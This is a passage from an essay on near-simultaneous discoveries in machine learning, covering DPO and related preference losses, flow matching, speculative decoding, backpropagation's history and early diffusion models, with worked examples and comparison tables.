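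The last of these methods shows that an arXiv date can be misleading. The record for *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An and colleagues, 2023) starts on 30 January 2023, four months before DPO, but the January version had a different title, *Designing an offline reinforcement learning objective from scratch* (2023), and its method learned from numerical rewards. The next version appeared on 8 October. The final version, from later that month, uses preferences and cites DPO as concurrent.

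An and colleagues score a whole policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how well it agrees with people's preferences. They use no reward model, but they still train a separate model to predict the preferences. In a small test on a language model, human judges gave their method a win rate of 70 percent, compared with 67 percent for PPO.

| Method | First public version | Another model needed to judge answers or behaviour | Tested on language models | Citations between it and DPO |
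|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | April 2023 | Usually | Yes | None |
| SLiC-HF | May 2023 | Not for training in the direct version | Yes | None |
| Hejna and Sadigh | May 2023 | No | No | They cite DPO as concurrent |
| Kang and colleagues | May 2023 | No | No | Neither discusses the other |
| An and colleagues | January 2023, without preferences | Yes, to predict preferences | Briefly | They cite DPO as concurrent |

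Rafailov and colleagues cite none of the five, even in a revision from July 2024. They also left RRHF and SLiC-HF out of their experiments, although both were obvious methods to compare with DPO. This suggests they did not know of either method while doing the work, but a group in a hurry might also have left out methods it knew about.

### Descendants

The methods that followed are descendants, because their authors started from DPO and changed something. Four of them are especially well known.

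Identity preference optimization (IPO), by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, addresses overfitting. If people always prefer one answer to another, DPO's loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. IPO sets a target for the margin and penalises the model for falling short of it or exceeding it.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Its weighting of those answers comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses.

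Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO) both drop the reference model. ORPO combines the preference loss with ordinary fine-tuning in a single stage. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred answer to outscore the rejected one by a set amount.

DPO has many other variants. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists CPO, α-DPO, β-DPO, rDPO and iterative DPO, among others. Researchers have also had a language model propose new preference losses.

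Some of DPO's descendants resemble its rivals more than DPO itself. SimPO's score is the same as RRHF's, apart from a constant factor. ORPO, like RRHF and SLiC-HF, combines a term that separates good answers from bad with one that imitates good answers. Without DPO, researchers could have reached something like SimPO or ORPO by improving the rival methods of April and May 2023.

### Three losses on one margin

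Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO, IPO and SLiC belong to a single family. Each method takes the margin m from the DPO formula and applies a different convex function to it, meaning a function whose graph never bends downwards. DPO uses the logistic loss, SLiC the hinge loss and IPO a squared loss. The table gives all three for β = 0.1, and its second row is the pair worked out above:

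| Log-ratio difference | Margin m | Logistic (DPO): −log σ(m) | Hinge (SLiC): max(0, 1 − m) | Squared (IPO): (m − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0 | 1 |

Training depends on how each loss changes with the margin, so the sizes of the losses in a row mean little on their own. At a margin of 0.5, all three losses push the two answers further apart. At 2, the logistic loss still pushes them apart weakly, the hinge loss has no effect, and the squared loss pulls them back together.

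The hinge column in this table uses DPO's log-ratios, which do not appear in the loss that Zhao and colleagues published. Tang and colleagues already had both methods in front of them when they found the common form. The table therefore does not prove that Zhao and colleagues had discovered DPO with a slightly different curve, and reading it that way is the kind of hindsight that Kuhn complained about in the case of energy conservation.

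Comparing the losses formally doesn't settle which methods count as the same idea. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) reduces preference losses to a standard algebraic form where it can. SimPO and ORPO reduce to the same form, DPO and IPO reduce to different ones, and KTO can't be reduced. DPO and IPO would therefore count as different ideas under this standard, but as two versions of the same idea under Tang and colleagues' family.

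### What the descendants can't show

The many methods similar to DPO don't show that somebody else would have discovered it almost immediately, because the researchers who developed these later variants started from DPO's derivation, code and results. They would have produced just as many variants if DPO had been five years ahead of its time.

Much of the growth in preference research came because DPO let people without the computing power for PPO take part. The number of DPO's descendants therefore shows how crowded the area had become by 2024, but it is a poor guide to how many people were close to finding the formula in the spring of 2023.

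DPO's descendants are more useful as evidence about one another. CPO, ORPO and SimPO all appeared in 2024, and all dropped the reference model. If the groups behind them worked separately, no single group was essential to that change. DPO prompted all three, and their timing shows how long the next step took once DPO was public.

### Why spring 2023

The early methods appeared so close together partly because of ChatGPT, which was then a few months old. RLHF had helped make OpenAI's models useful to the public, and many groups now wanted to train similar ones. Yuan and colleagues begin their paper with ChatGPT and GPT-4, and used ChatGPT to score answers for their own chatbot.

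They also needed models they could modify. In early 2023, Meta released LLaMA, and Stanford released Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of it. With these, Yuan and colleagues could complete a typical training run in four to six hours on eight graphics processors. A year earlier, a group outside the largest companies would have had fewer good models to choose from.

Open models were less important for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues ran their summarization experiment on GPT-J, whose weights had been public since 2021, using human preferences that OpenAI researchers had collected by 2020. They used GPT-4 as a judge, but humans could have done this instead. The derivation needed no model. So the recent releases did not make DPO possible, though they probably gave more people a reason to look for something like it.

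The difficulty of PPO gave researchers another reason to look for alternatives. Yuan and colleagues advertised that their method added only 30 lines to ordinary fine-tuning code. Zhao and colleagues considered PPO so hard to get right that they compared their model with the published outputs of an older PPO model instead of training one themselves. By their count, PPO holds four times as many parameters in memory as their method, SLiC-HF. Researchers had known about these problems for years, but far more people had to deal with them once building chatbots became popular.

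ChatGPT is a weaker explanation for the robotics papers. Hejna and Sadigh were worried that errors in a reward model spread to everything trained on it. They tested their method on human preferences that Changyeon Kim and colleagues had recently collected for a system called Preference Transformer. The other two robotics groups also discuss that system or compare their methods with it, so a shared benchmark may have prompted the robotics work.

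Conference deadlines probably influenced when these papers appeared. NeurIPS, which accepted the DPO paper, had its submission deadline in May 2023, and researchers often post a preprint soon after submitting. Two groups that finished months apart could have waited for the same deadline, so the small gaps between these papers are weak evidence about the rate of discovery.

### Whether the choice of method matters

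If the rival methods work as well as DPO, the field would have lost little in practice without DPO, even if nobody else had found the same formula for years. Recent comparisons give this some support.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests many variants on the same four models, two of them base models and two already trained to follow instructions. No method was best throughout. On the base models, ORPO had the highest average scores, and SLiC-HF and KTO were competitive. The differences were less clear on the instruction-following models, where DPO did well on following instructions and general knowledge, while IPO and CPO did better on mathematics and hard science questions.

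*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) reports a narrower test, on conversations with people in distress. DPO, SimPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO all worked, and some beat DPO. The experimenters adjusted only the settings specific to each method and kept the other training settings the same.

Small differences in such tests can come from tuning. According to *SimPER* (2025), IPO has one setting to adjust, SimPO two and KTO three. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that SimPO and KTO benefited from their extra settings in its own comparison, though both still lost to the method the paper proposes. New methods usually win in the papers that introduce them, so the survey is probably the better guide.

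The data and the way a model learns from it may matter more than the shape of the loss. DPO is an offline method that learns from a fixed set of choices. In an iterative version, the model writes new answers during training, another model judges them, and training continues on the new pairs. Iterative versions generally do better. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments to find out why and concluded that a key factor was the iterative procedure's separate preference model. Rafailov and colleagues had removed a very similar component. Zhang's method restores a preference model by training one first, then using its predictions to train the language model offline.

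According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DPO and its relatives added to the available methods without making RLHF obsolete. A lab that already had a working RLHF system would probably have lost little if DPO had come a year later. Small groups that could not run PPO would have lost more, but they would still have had SLiC-HF.

### How long DPO would have waited

How long DPO would have been delayed without Rafailov and colleagues depends on what we count as DPO. If we mean a simple way to train a language model on preferences without reinforcement learning, the delay would have been close to zero, because RRHF was already public and SLiC-HF appeared in the same month. Both had real weaknesses when they learned directly from human choices, but so many people were working on the problem that somebody would probably have fixed these within a year.

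It is less certain how soon someone else would have found the exact formula. Hejna and Sadigh published a more general result in May 2023, and anyone who applied it to a language model and worked through the algebra would have found DPO. They were well placed to do this because they had named language models as a next step. A delay of several months seems more likely than one of several years, but this is a judgement about what a few people would have done next, and publication dates cannot confirm it.

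The best argument for a longer delay is that nobody found the formula for three years. If the rate of discovery had stayed at one every three years, the chance of a second discovery within a month of the first would have been less than 3 percent. The rate had probably risen by 2023, for the reasons above. But the closest match came from people who shared a university and a co-author with the discoverers, so it may reflect what one community at Stanford knew rather than what the whole field was about to find.

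The delay from losing one group's work could therefore be very different from the delay from losing both. Without the DPO paper, the field would still have had Hejna and Sadigh's result. Without either, it would have had RRHF, SLiC-HF and two robotics methods, none of which contains the cancellation of Z(x). The field might then have spent years improving ranking losses without the derivation that connects them to RLHF, though later comparisons suggest the models might not have been much worse.

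Without DPO, researchers would still have lacked its derivation, which made the purpose of the loss clear and gave them a clear starting point for IPO and many of the other methods. SLiC-HF might have attracted just as much work if DPO had not existed, or it might have remained one useful trick among several. We can't tell which from its history after May 2023, because DPO was also available by then.

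## Flow matching and speculative decoding

Hejna and Sadigh needed an appendix to show that their method contained DPO. In the two cases below, by contrast, separate groups published nearly the same formula as their main result. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into images or other data, and three groups posted versions of it in September and October 2022. Speculative decoding makes a language model generate text faster without changing the probabilities of its output, and two groups posted it, one in November 2022 and the other in February 2023. The ideas clearly match, so the harder questions are whether the groups worked independently and why they had the same ideas at about the same time.

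### Turning noise into data

Suppose we want to train a network on existing photographs so that it can produce new ones. A flow starts with random noise at time 0 and moves it gradually until it looks like a photograph at time 1. The network gives the velocity of this motion at every point and time. To generate an image, a program draws some noise and moves it in small steps, using the network to compute the velocity at each step.

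Ricky Chen and colleagues introduced flows of this kind in 2018. Training them was slow because the usual method repeatedly simulated the whole path from noise to data. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, were much easier to train and had become the leading image generators by 2022. But their theory relied on random processes, and they needed many steps to make one image.

Flow matching trains the velocity directly, with no simulation. It takes a noise sample x_0, a data sample x_1 and a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two samples:

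x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t·x_1

As t increases, x_t moves in a straight line from x_0 to x_1 with velocity x_1 − x_0. The network sees only x_t and t, and has to predict this velocity. Its loss is the average of

‖v(x_t, t) − (x_1 − x_0)‖²

With one-dimensional data, let x_0 = −1, x_1 = 3 and t = 0.25. Then x_t = 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and the target is 3 − (−1) = 4. For this pair, the network should learn that a point at 0 moves right at speed 4 when t = 0.25. For an image, the same calculation applies to each pixel value.

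Other pairs pass through the same point. If x_0 = 1 and x_1 = −3, then x_t is again 0 at t = 0.25, but the target is −4. The network can't match both targets, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is 0 if the two pairs are equally common.

All three groups proved that following the average velocities still turns the noise distribution into the data distribution. The averaging does change which noise ends up as which data. Paths in a flow cannot cross, so if the training data consisted of these two pairs with a little blur added, noise near −1 would end near −3 and noise near 1 would end near 3. Half the results would still be near 3 and half near −3, as in the data, but each point would travel about 2 instead of 4.

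### Three derivations of one loss

Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), at the University of Texas at Austin, posted *Flow Straight and Fast* in early September and called their method rectified flow. They wanted to generate images in fewer steps, which is easier with straight paths because a program can follow each one in a single step. The averaging bends the paths, so they added reflow, which trains a second flow on pairs of noise and images produced by the first.

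On small images, reflow greatly improved one-step generation. Liu and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. With one step, their first flow produced unusable images, with an FID of 378, while the second scored 12.21. Training the second flow further for one-step generation lowered the score to 4.85.

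Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants*, came from a physics centre and a mathematics institute at New York University. They posted their paper at the end of September. Their interest was the general problem of transporting one probability distribution to another, and they allowed any smooth path between x_0 and x_1, which they called an interpolant. Their usual choice was a curve:

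x_t = cos(πt/2)·x_0 + sin(πt/2)·x_1

"Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants" defines the loss as the average of |v|² − 2v·u, where v is the velocity the network predicts and u is the velocity along the path. Adding |u|² turns this into the squared error |v − u|². Since |u|² doesn't depend on the network, the same network minimizes both losses.

Lipman, Chen and colleagues, at Meta and the Weizmann Institute in Israel, posted *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* in early October 2022. They wanted to train the 2018 kind of flow on large image collections. In their version, each path ends in a tiny cloud of width σ around a data sample instead of exactly on it. The straight path becomes x_t = (1 − (1 − σ)t)x_0 + t·x_1, with target x_1 − (1 − σ)x_0. Setting σ to zero gives rectified flow.

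The differences are small even in numbers. For x_0 = −1, x_1 = 3 and t = 0.25, the three methods train the network on these values:

| Method | Position x_t | Target velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified flow | 0 | 4 |
| Flow matching, with σ = 0.01 | −0.0025 | 3.99 |
| Stochastic interpolant, with the curved path | 0.22 | 4.95 |

The curved path gives different numbers, but it is one case of an extension to arbitrary smooth curves that Liu and colleagues also described. The groups therefore differed mainly in which path they recommended. Another difference was that Lipman and colleagues always started from Gaussian noise, while the other two groups allowed any starting distribution. Liu and colleagues, for example, started from pictures of human faces and turned them into cat faces.

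Lipman and colleagues provided the most direct evidence that the choice of path matters. They trained the same network in several ways on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Training with straight paths gave an FID of 14.45, and generating each image required 138 network evaluations. The same loss with a diffusion model's path gave an FID of 16.88 and required 187 evaluations, while a standard diffusion loss gave 17.36 and required 264.

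Flow matching is a real multiple discovery by Patinkin's test, because each group presented training without simulation as its main contribution and derived essentially the same loss for it.

### Separate routes to the same place

The three papers have no authors or institutions in common, and the groups' earlier work shows how each could have reached the idea alone. Four of the five people behind flow matching had posted another simulation-free method in July 2022. Lipman and colleagues write that training this earlier method on small batches of data gave biased results, a flaw that flow matching fixed. Two members of the Texas group had posted a paper in August on diffusion "bridges", random processes that end at a chosen data point. Liu and colleagues write that removing the randomness made it clear that paths should be straight. Vanden-Eijnden had been publishing on maps between distributions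 since at least 2010.

The rectified flow paper had been public for about three weeks when the New York group finished its own, so the group could have read it. But Liu and colleagues recommended straight lines as the default, and anyone starting from their paper would probably have kept them. Lipman and colleagues had about a month, which is very little time for their experiments, since one model alone took 500,000 training steps on batches of about 1,500 images.

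All three groups now describe the work as concurrent. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden call the other papers "co-incident", and Lipman and colleagues say that the other two groups arrived at similar objectives. The first version of the rectified flow paper, *Flow Straight and Fast*, appeared too early to mention either group, but the conference version (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2023) credits both and adds a fourth, Eric Heitz and colleagues. These acknowledgements are weaker evidence than the earlier papers. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden must have added at least one acknowledgement in a revision, since they cite a paper that came out after their own.

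The groups did share a literature, and all three cite 2020 work by Yang Song and colleagues, who showed that a diffusion model can be converted into a flow with no randomness. Because the flow generates the images, it is natural to ask whether one can learn it without the diffusion model, and all three groups asked this. The success of diffusion models had also made the question much more valuable. Together, these developments look like a common trigger, though they were spread over two years rather than coming from a single release.

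The field would have had the shared loss about three weeks later without Liu and colleagues, and about a month later without the New York group as well. Without any of the three groups, the delay might still have been only some months, if Heitz and colleagues were as independent as Liu and colleagues suggest. Kirill Neklyudov and colleagues also published a related method at about this time. But Liu and colleagues list reflow among the features that set their work apart, and the dates of the other papers don't show how long it would have taken to appear without their work.

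### What a deadline does to the dates

All three papers appeared at ICLR 2023, which required abstracts by 21 September 2022 and full papers by 28 September, and said it would make no exceptions. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden posted their preprint within days of the deadline, and Lipman and colleagues posted theirs about a week later. The deadline probably explains much of why these two dates are so close, but it doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues posted three weeks before it.

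For example, suppose two groups finish the same work on random dates in the 120 days before a deadline. On average, they finish 40 days apart. If both wait for the deadline and post on random dates in the ten days after it, their preprints appear 3.3 days apart on average. Someone who estimated the rate of discovery from the preprints would get a figure about twelve times too high.

Deadlines can also widen the gap between papers' release dates. A group that finishes two days too late for ICLR may aim for the next large conference, whose deadline is about four months away. Two groups that finished in the same week could then look as if one had followed the other. But the late group would often post its paper as soon as it saw a rival's preprint, which would narrow the gap.

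Without the first group, the field would have waited 3.3 days longer, but that gap is poor evidence that further groups were close behind.

Having three groups strengthens the evidence for a high rate of discovery, but the deadline weakens it. Suppose the average wait for another group had been five years. The chance that two more groups would finish within a month of the first would then be about 1 in 7,300. If the deadline had squeezed four months of finishing dates into one, we should instead use the chance that two more would finish within four months, which is about 1 in 470. Deep learning produces thousands of ideas a year, so a few coincidences this unlikely would happen by luck, and those are the ones people talk about. Still, the groups arrived by separate routes, so it is much more likely that the rate had risen by 2022 than that they coincided by luck.

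### One method with several names

Researchers now mostly treat the three papers as one discovery. Slides from a 2024 NeurIPS tutorial present the straight-line loss as the simplest version of flow matching and list all three papers under it. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) credits flow matching to Lipman and colleagues but defines the path with a general interpolant, as Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden did.

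The method has spread well beyond images. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists large-scale uses in video, speech, other audio, protein modelling and robotics. *Symmetrical Flow Matching* (2025) applies it to segmenting and classifying images as well as generating them. As with DPO, these later uses show that the idea was valuable, but they don't show how many people were close to discovering it in 2022.

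### Drafting and checking

Speculative decoding deals with a different kind of slowness. For each token a language model writes, the chips must read all the model's parameters from memory. With a large model, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the model can check several proposed tokens in one pass in about the time it needs to write one.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model computes, in a single pass, the probability it would have given each one. The algorithm then accepts or rejects the tokens from left to right. At the first rejection, it replaces that token and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts the whole draft, the large model's pass also supplies one extra token.

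The difficult part is to do this without changing the large model's behaviour. Let p(x) be the probability that the large model gives to a token x, and q(x) the draft model's probability. The program accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x))

After a rejection, it draws the replacement from a corrected distribution, which is proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Suppose the next word can only be "tea" or "coffee". The draft model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The draft model proposes "tea" twice as often as the large model would, so the program accepts it only half the time (0.3/0.6). It always accepts "coffee", because 0.7/0.4 is greater than 1.

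| Word | Drafted (q) | Chance of acceptance | Drafted and accepted | Added after a rejection | Total | Large model (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| coffee | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The program rejects the draft 30 percent of the time. The correction is max(0, 0.3 − 0.6) = 0 for "tea" and max(0, 0.7 − 0.4) = 0.3 for "coffee", so the replacement is always "coffee". Overall, the program outputs "tea" 30 percent of the time and "coffee" 70 percent, exactly matching the large model. If it had drawn the replacement from the large model's ordinary probabilities, "tea" would have come out 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 39 percent of the time instead of 30.

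The same argument works for any number of words. The chance that the small model drafts x and the program accepts it is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals the smaller of p(x) and q(x). The correction adds the remaining p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), so the total chance of outputting x is p(x). A poor draft model makes the method slower but can't change the distribution of the output.

In the example, the program accepts 70 percent of drafted words. If that rate held at every position, a draft of three words would yield 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ = 2.53 words per pass of the large model. If drafting took no time, text would appear 2.53 times as fast. But the large model would do 1.58 times as much arithmetic, because it would also check words that the program discards. The method therefore helps only when the chips have computing capacity to spare.

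### Google Research and DeepMind

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias at Google Research published this rule in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (November 2022). Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published it about two months later in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). The formulas are the same except that the DeepMind paper uses p for the small model and q for the large one.

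| | Leviathan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | T5-XXL, 11 billion parameters | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters |
| Draft model (fastest tested by Leviathan and colleagues) | 77 million parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Hardware | One chip | 16 chips |
| Speed-up on summaries, random sampling | 2.3 times | 1.92 times |
| Speed-up on summaries, likeliest token only | 3.1 times | 2.01 times |
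| Speed-up on another task, random sampling | 2.6 times (translation) | 2.46 times (programming) |

The two groups used different models, hardware and test sets, so Google Research's larger speed-ups don't mean that its version was better. Test scores hardly changed in the DeepMind experiments. Chinchilla solved 45.1 percent of programming problems with ordinary decoding and 47.0 percent with the faster method, a difference that random sampling could easily produce.

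The two papers overlap less beyond the shared rule. Leviathan and colleagues derived formulas for the expected speed-up and the best draft length, and mostly used existing small models. They found that even a table of which word tends to follow which, used as the draft model, could make translation 1.25 times as fast. Chen and colleagues focused on large models spread over many chips. An ordinary model with 7 billion parameters ran more slowly on 16 chips than on four, so they trained a wide draft model with only eight layers. It needed 1.8 milliseconds per token, compared with 14.1 for Chinchilla.

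Chen and colleagues state that they worked "concurrently and independently" and that the core idea is the same. In a later version of their paper, Leviathan and colleagues call the DeepMind work an independent implementation of speculative decoding, which is slightly less generous because a group can implement an idea independently after reading about it. Neither statement establishes when the DeepMind group first had the idea. But by early February the group had trained a new draft model and tested it on a 70-billion-parameter system, so the work may well have begun before the Google paper appeared.

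Alphabet owned both organisations, which were separate at the time. Both groups used the same type of chip and built on the same earlier research at Google. The gap between the papers is about as long as the one between scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting. The case for independence is stronger than it was for that pair, because these papers have no authors in common and one group says it worked independently. But a discovery shared by two groups inside one company is still poor evidence of what outsiders were about to find.

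### The 2018 version

Most of the idea behind speculative decoding had already appeared in 2018. *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit, 2018) sped up translation and image generation by having a model predict several tokens ahead and then check the predictions in parallel. The basic method keeps a prediction only if it matches the model's most likely token, so it works for greedy decoding, which always picks that token, but not for the random sampling that chatbots commonly use. It also requires extra training. *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) treats this work as the first attempt at speculative decoding, and the 2022 and 2023 papers as the extension to random sampling.

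Researchers outside Google were also working on drafting and checking. Leviathan and colleagues cite a 2021 grammar-correction method by Xin Sun, Tao Ge and colleagues that uses the original sentence as the draft, since most of it will stay the same. In March 2022, Ge, Heming Xia and others posted a method with a separate drafting model. The current version of that paper, titled *Speculative Decoding* (2022), presents the work as the first to apply the idea explicitly to models that turn one sequence into another, such as translators.

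The two Alphabet groups added the acceptance rule. It resembles rejection sampling, a standard technique in statistics, but rejects fewer drafted words. In the tea and coffee example, ordinary rejection sampling would accept 57 percent of drafted words instead of 70. The proof takes a few lines, and a statistician could have written it in 2018 if asked. So the rule, like DPO's formula, may have been postmature, found late because few people had a reason to look for it.

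### Independence and commercial pressure

Researchers had more reason to look for such a method as models grew. Chen and colleagues mention language models of more than 500 billion parameters, which are slow and expensive to run. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Looking back at speculative decoding*, recall that slow models were a problem for products that people use directly. The pressure has increased since then, and Narasimhan and Menon (2025), in *Speculative cascades*, call faster and cheaper output a critical challenge as Google serves more users. ChatGPT came out in the same month as the first of the two papers, so it can't have prompted that work, although it may have encouraged DeepMind to publish quickly.

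Commercial pressure was weaker for flow matching than for speculative decoding. Better image generators were worth money, and Meta paid for some of the research, but two of the three groups were entirely academic and were interested for mathematical reasons. Yet the evidence of independent discovery is better for flow matching. Three groups with different backgrounds, no common employer and a record of earlier attempts arrived at the same loss function, so it is hard to believe that any one of them was essential.

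The argument for replaceability in speculative decoding depends more on incentives than on the two papers. Any company that ran a large language model could save time by drafting and checking, and people outside Google had already published versions for greedy decoding. Without Leviathan and colleagues, the sampling rule would have arrived about two months later. Without either group, the delay would probably have been less than a year, because anyone who tried to use the greedy version in a chatbot would have noticed that it lacked a rule for sampling. This is a guess, and it may be too low, since the rule took four years to appear after 2018.

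Companies have continued to improve speculative decoding. In a comparison of open-source implementations, *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* gives the original technique speed-ups of 1.05 to 2.02 times. Apple's *Mirror Speculative Decoding* reports speed-ups of 2.8 to 5.8 times on models with 14 to 66 billion parameters.

The same pressure gives companies a reason to keep such methods secret. A trick that halves the time a model needs is worth more to its owner if competitors don't have it, and customers can't easily tell whether a provider is using it. Other companies may have found the acceptance rule before November 2022 and said nothing. If so, it was easier to discover than it seems from the two papers, but without those papers everyone else might still have waited a long time to learn of it.

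## Ideas that waited: backpropagation and diffusion models

The acceptance rule for speculative decoding appeared more than four years after most of the idea was public. Two other important ideas were also slow to catch on. Seppo Linnainmaa worked out backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, 16 years before the paper that made it popular. The first diffusion model attracted little interest for about four years. In both cases, other people rediscovered the idea without knowing about the earlier work, so these are multiples, but the discoveries were years apart instead of weeks.

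### How backpropagation works

A neural network learns by changing its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Backpropagation calculates how the error changes with each weight, starting from the error and working backwards. For example, a tiny network with input x = 2 and weights w_1 = 3 and w_2 = 0.5 first computes h = w_1 × x = 6, then y = w_2 × h = 3. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is (3 − 2)² = 1. The error changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 for each unit of y. Since y changes by 0.5 for each unit of h, the error changes by 2 × 0.5 = 1 for each unit of h. And h changes by 2 for each unit of w_1, so the error changes by 1 × 2 = 2 for each unit of w_1. Raising w_1 by 0.01 would raise the error by about 0.02, so training should lower w_1 a little.

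Multiplying rates in this way is the chain rule, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. Backpropagation saves work by reusing the intermediate results. The rate for h is used for every weight that feeds into h, so one backward pass gives the rates for all the weights and takes roughly as much computation as running the network once. The alternative is to change one weight at a time and run the network again after each change. For NETtalk, a network of the mid-1980s that learned to read English text aloud, that would have meant 18,629 extra runs for every update, one for each weight.

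### Sixteen years of rediscovery

Researchers in the early 1960s knew the chain rule and badly wanted a way to train networks with more than one layer. Frank Rosenblatt described a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" in 1962, but he had to improvise its rules for the first layer. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single layer by following the slope of the error, then tried for years to train two and failed. All three mostly used units that output one of two values, as they believed real neurons did. A small change in a weight usually leaves such an output unchanged, so there is no useful rate of change to pass back to earlier layers.

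Control theorists, who study how to steer machines such as rockets, already used a calculation very similar to backpropagation. According to *The Backstory of Backpropagation*, a history based largely on interviews with the discoverers, a slight generalisation of their method would have been enough. Yet years passed before anyone connected the control theorists' mathematics to the problem of training neural networks. This delay is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Merton's argument for inevitability. The history's author is still puzzled by it and puts bad luck first among the possible explanations, ahead of the mistaken picture of neurons.

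| Discoverer | Date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970 | A master's thesis in Finnish about rounding errors, which hardly anyone cited before the 2010s |
| Paul Werbos | About 1971 | A doctoral thesis in 1974 and a paper on neural networks in 1982 |
| David Rumelhart | 1982 | A paper in *Nature* with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986, which became famous |
| David Parker | 1985 | A technical report |
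| Yann LeCun | 1985 | A conference paper in French on a closely related method |

Werbos did try to spread the idea. By his own account, his committee at Harvard first doubted that the method would work and later called it too trivial for a doctorate. Stephen Grossberg, an expert on neural networks, told him that it was either already known or wrong. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, declined to support him because everybody "knew" that a neuron gives only 1 or 0. Werbos finally got his doctorate by using the method to fit a model of nationalism. These are Werbos's own recollections, but Laveen Kanal, a pattern-recognition researcher, confirmed a later episode in which he borrowed the thesis in 1975 and let it get buried under other papers.

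Rumelhart arrived at backpropagation by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule, and realised only afterwards that he was following the slope of the error. Hinton told him that the method wouldn't work, and in 1983 Rumelhart chose to give a talk about a different one. Hinton spent more than a year trying to improve a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, before he came back to backpropagation. None of his ten students wanted to program it, so he did it himself in a weekend.

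Neural-network research would have lost very little without Linnainmaa, because neither Werbos nor Rumelhart got backpropagation from him. The field would still have had Parker's and LeCun's versions by 1985 if Rumelhart had never worked on it, but it is much less clear that either would have persuaded as many people as the *Nature* paper did.

### The priority dispute

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has long argued, including in *Who invented backpropagation?*, that the credit belongs to Linnainmaa. Linnainmaa gave the first explicit and efficient version for networks with arbitrary connections, with computer code, though he didn't mention neural networks. Stuart Dreyfus used the method in 1973 to adjust the settings of control systems, and Werbos's thesis contains only a preliminary discussion of neural networks. The software that researchers now use is a good argument for Schmidhuber's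 view, because it applies Linnainmaa's general procedure, which mathematicians call the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, to whatever calculation the user writes.

Hinton does not claim to have invented backpropagation. In a Reddit post reported by Synced (2020), he called press stories that he had invented it "completely wrong" and said he had received too much credit. The case for the 1986 paper is that it showed what neural networks could do with the method. Rumelhart had said much the same in a 1995 interview. He counted at least three independent discoveries but thought the earlier discoverers had not done much with theirs. He admitted that his group could have searched the literature better.

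The two sides mostly agree on who came first but disagree about how much that should count. *The Backstory of Backpropagation* takes a third position and favours Werbos, who found the method independently and whose work neural-network researchers took up after 1982. But Rumelhart said he did not know Werbos had worked on it, so the most influential paper did not draw on Werbos's work.

### From noise to images

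*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) introduced diffusion models, borrowing the idea from the physics of processes such as ink spreading through water. The method adds random noise to a picture step by step until only noise is left. If each step is small enough, the step that undoes it has the same simple form, a bell curve, so a neural network only has to learn the centre and width of that curve at each step. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and applies the learned reverse steps one by one.

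Their results were competitive by their own measures. On handwritten digits, their model scored 317, close to the 325 of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a rival method invented a year earlier. On artificial pictures of overlapping circles, it beat the previous best model by 1.489 to 1.244. They also published their code, so anyone interested could have tried the method.

In Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art*, Sohl-Dickstein recalls squinting at a coloured blob from his diffusion model and thinking it looked like a truck. GANs were much faster and made better-looking pictures. The article describes the diffusion model as dormant until two graduate students, Yang Song and Jonathan Ho, made the advances that revived it.

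Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, started from a different question. They wanted a network to learn the "score", the direction in which a picture's pixels should change to make the picture more probable. If noise of size σ turns a pixel value x into x′, the network's target is

−(x′ − x)/σ²

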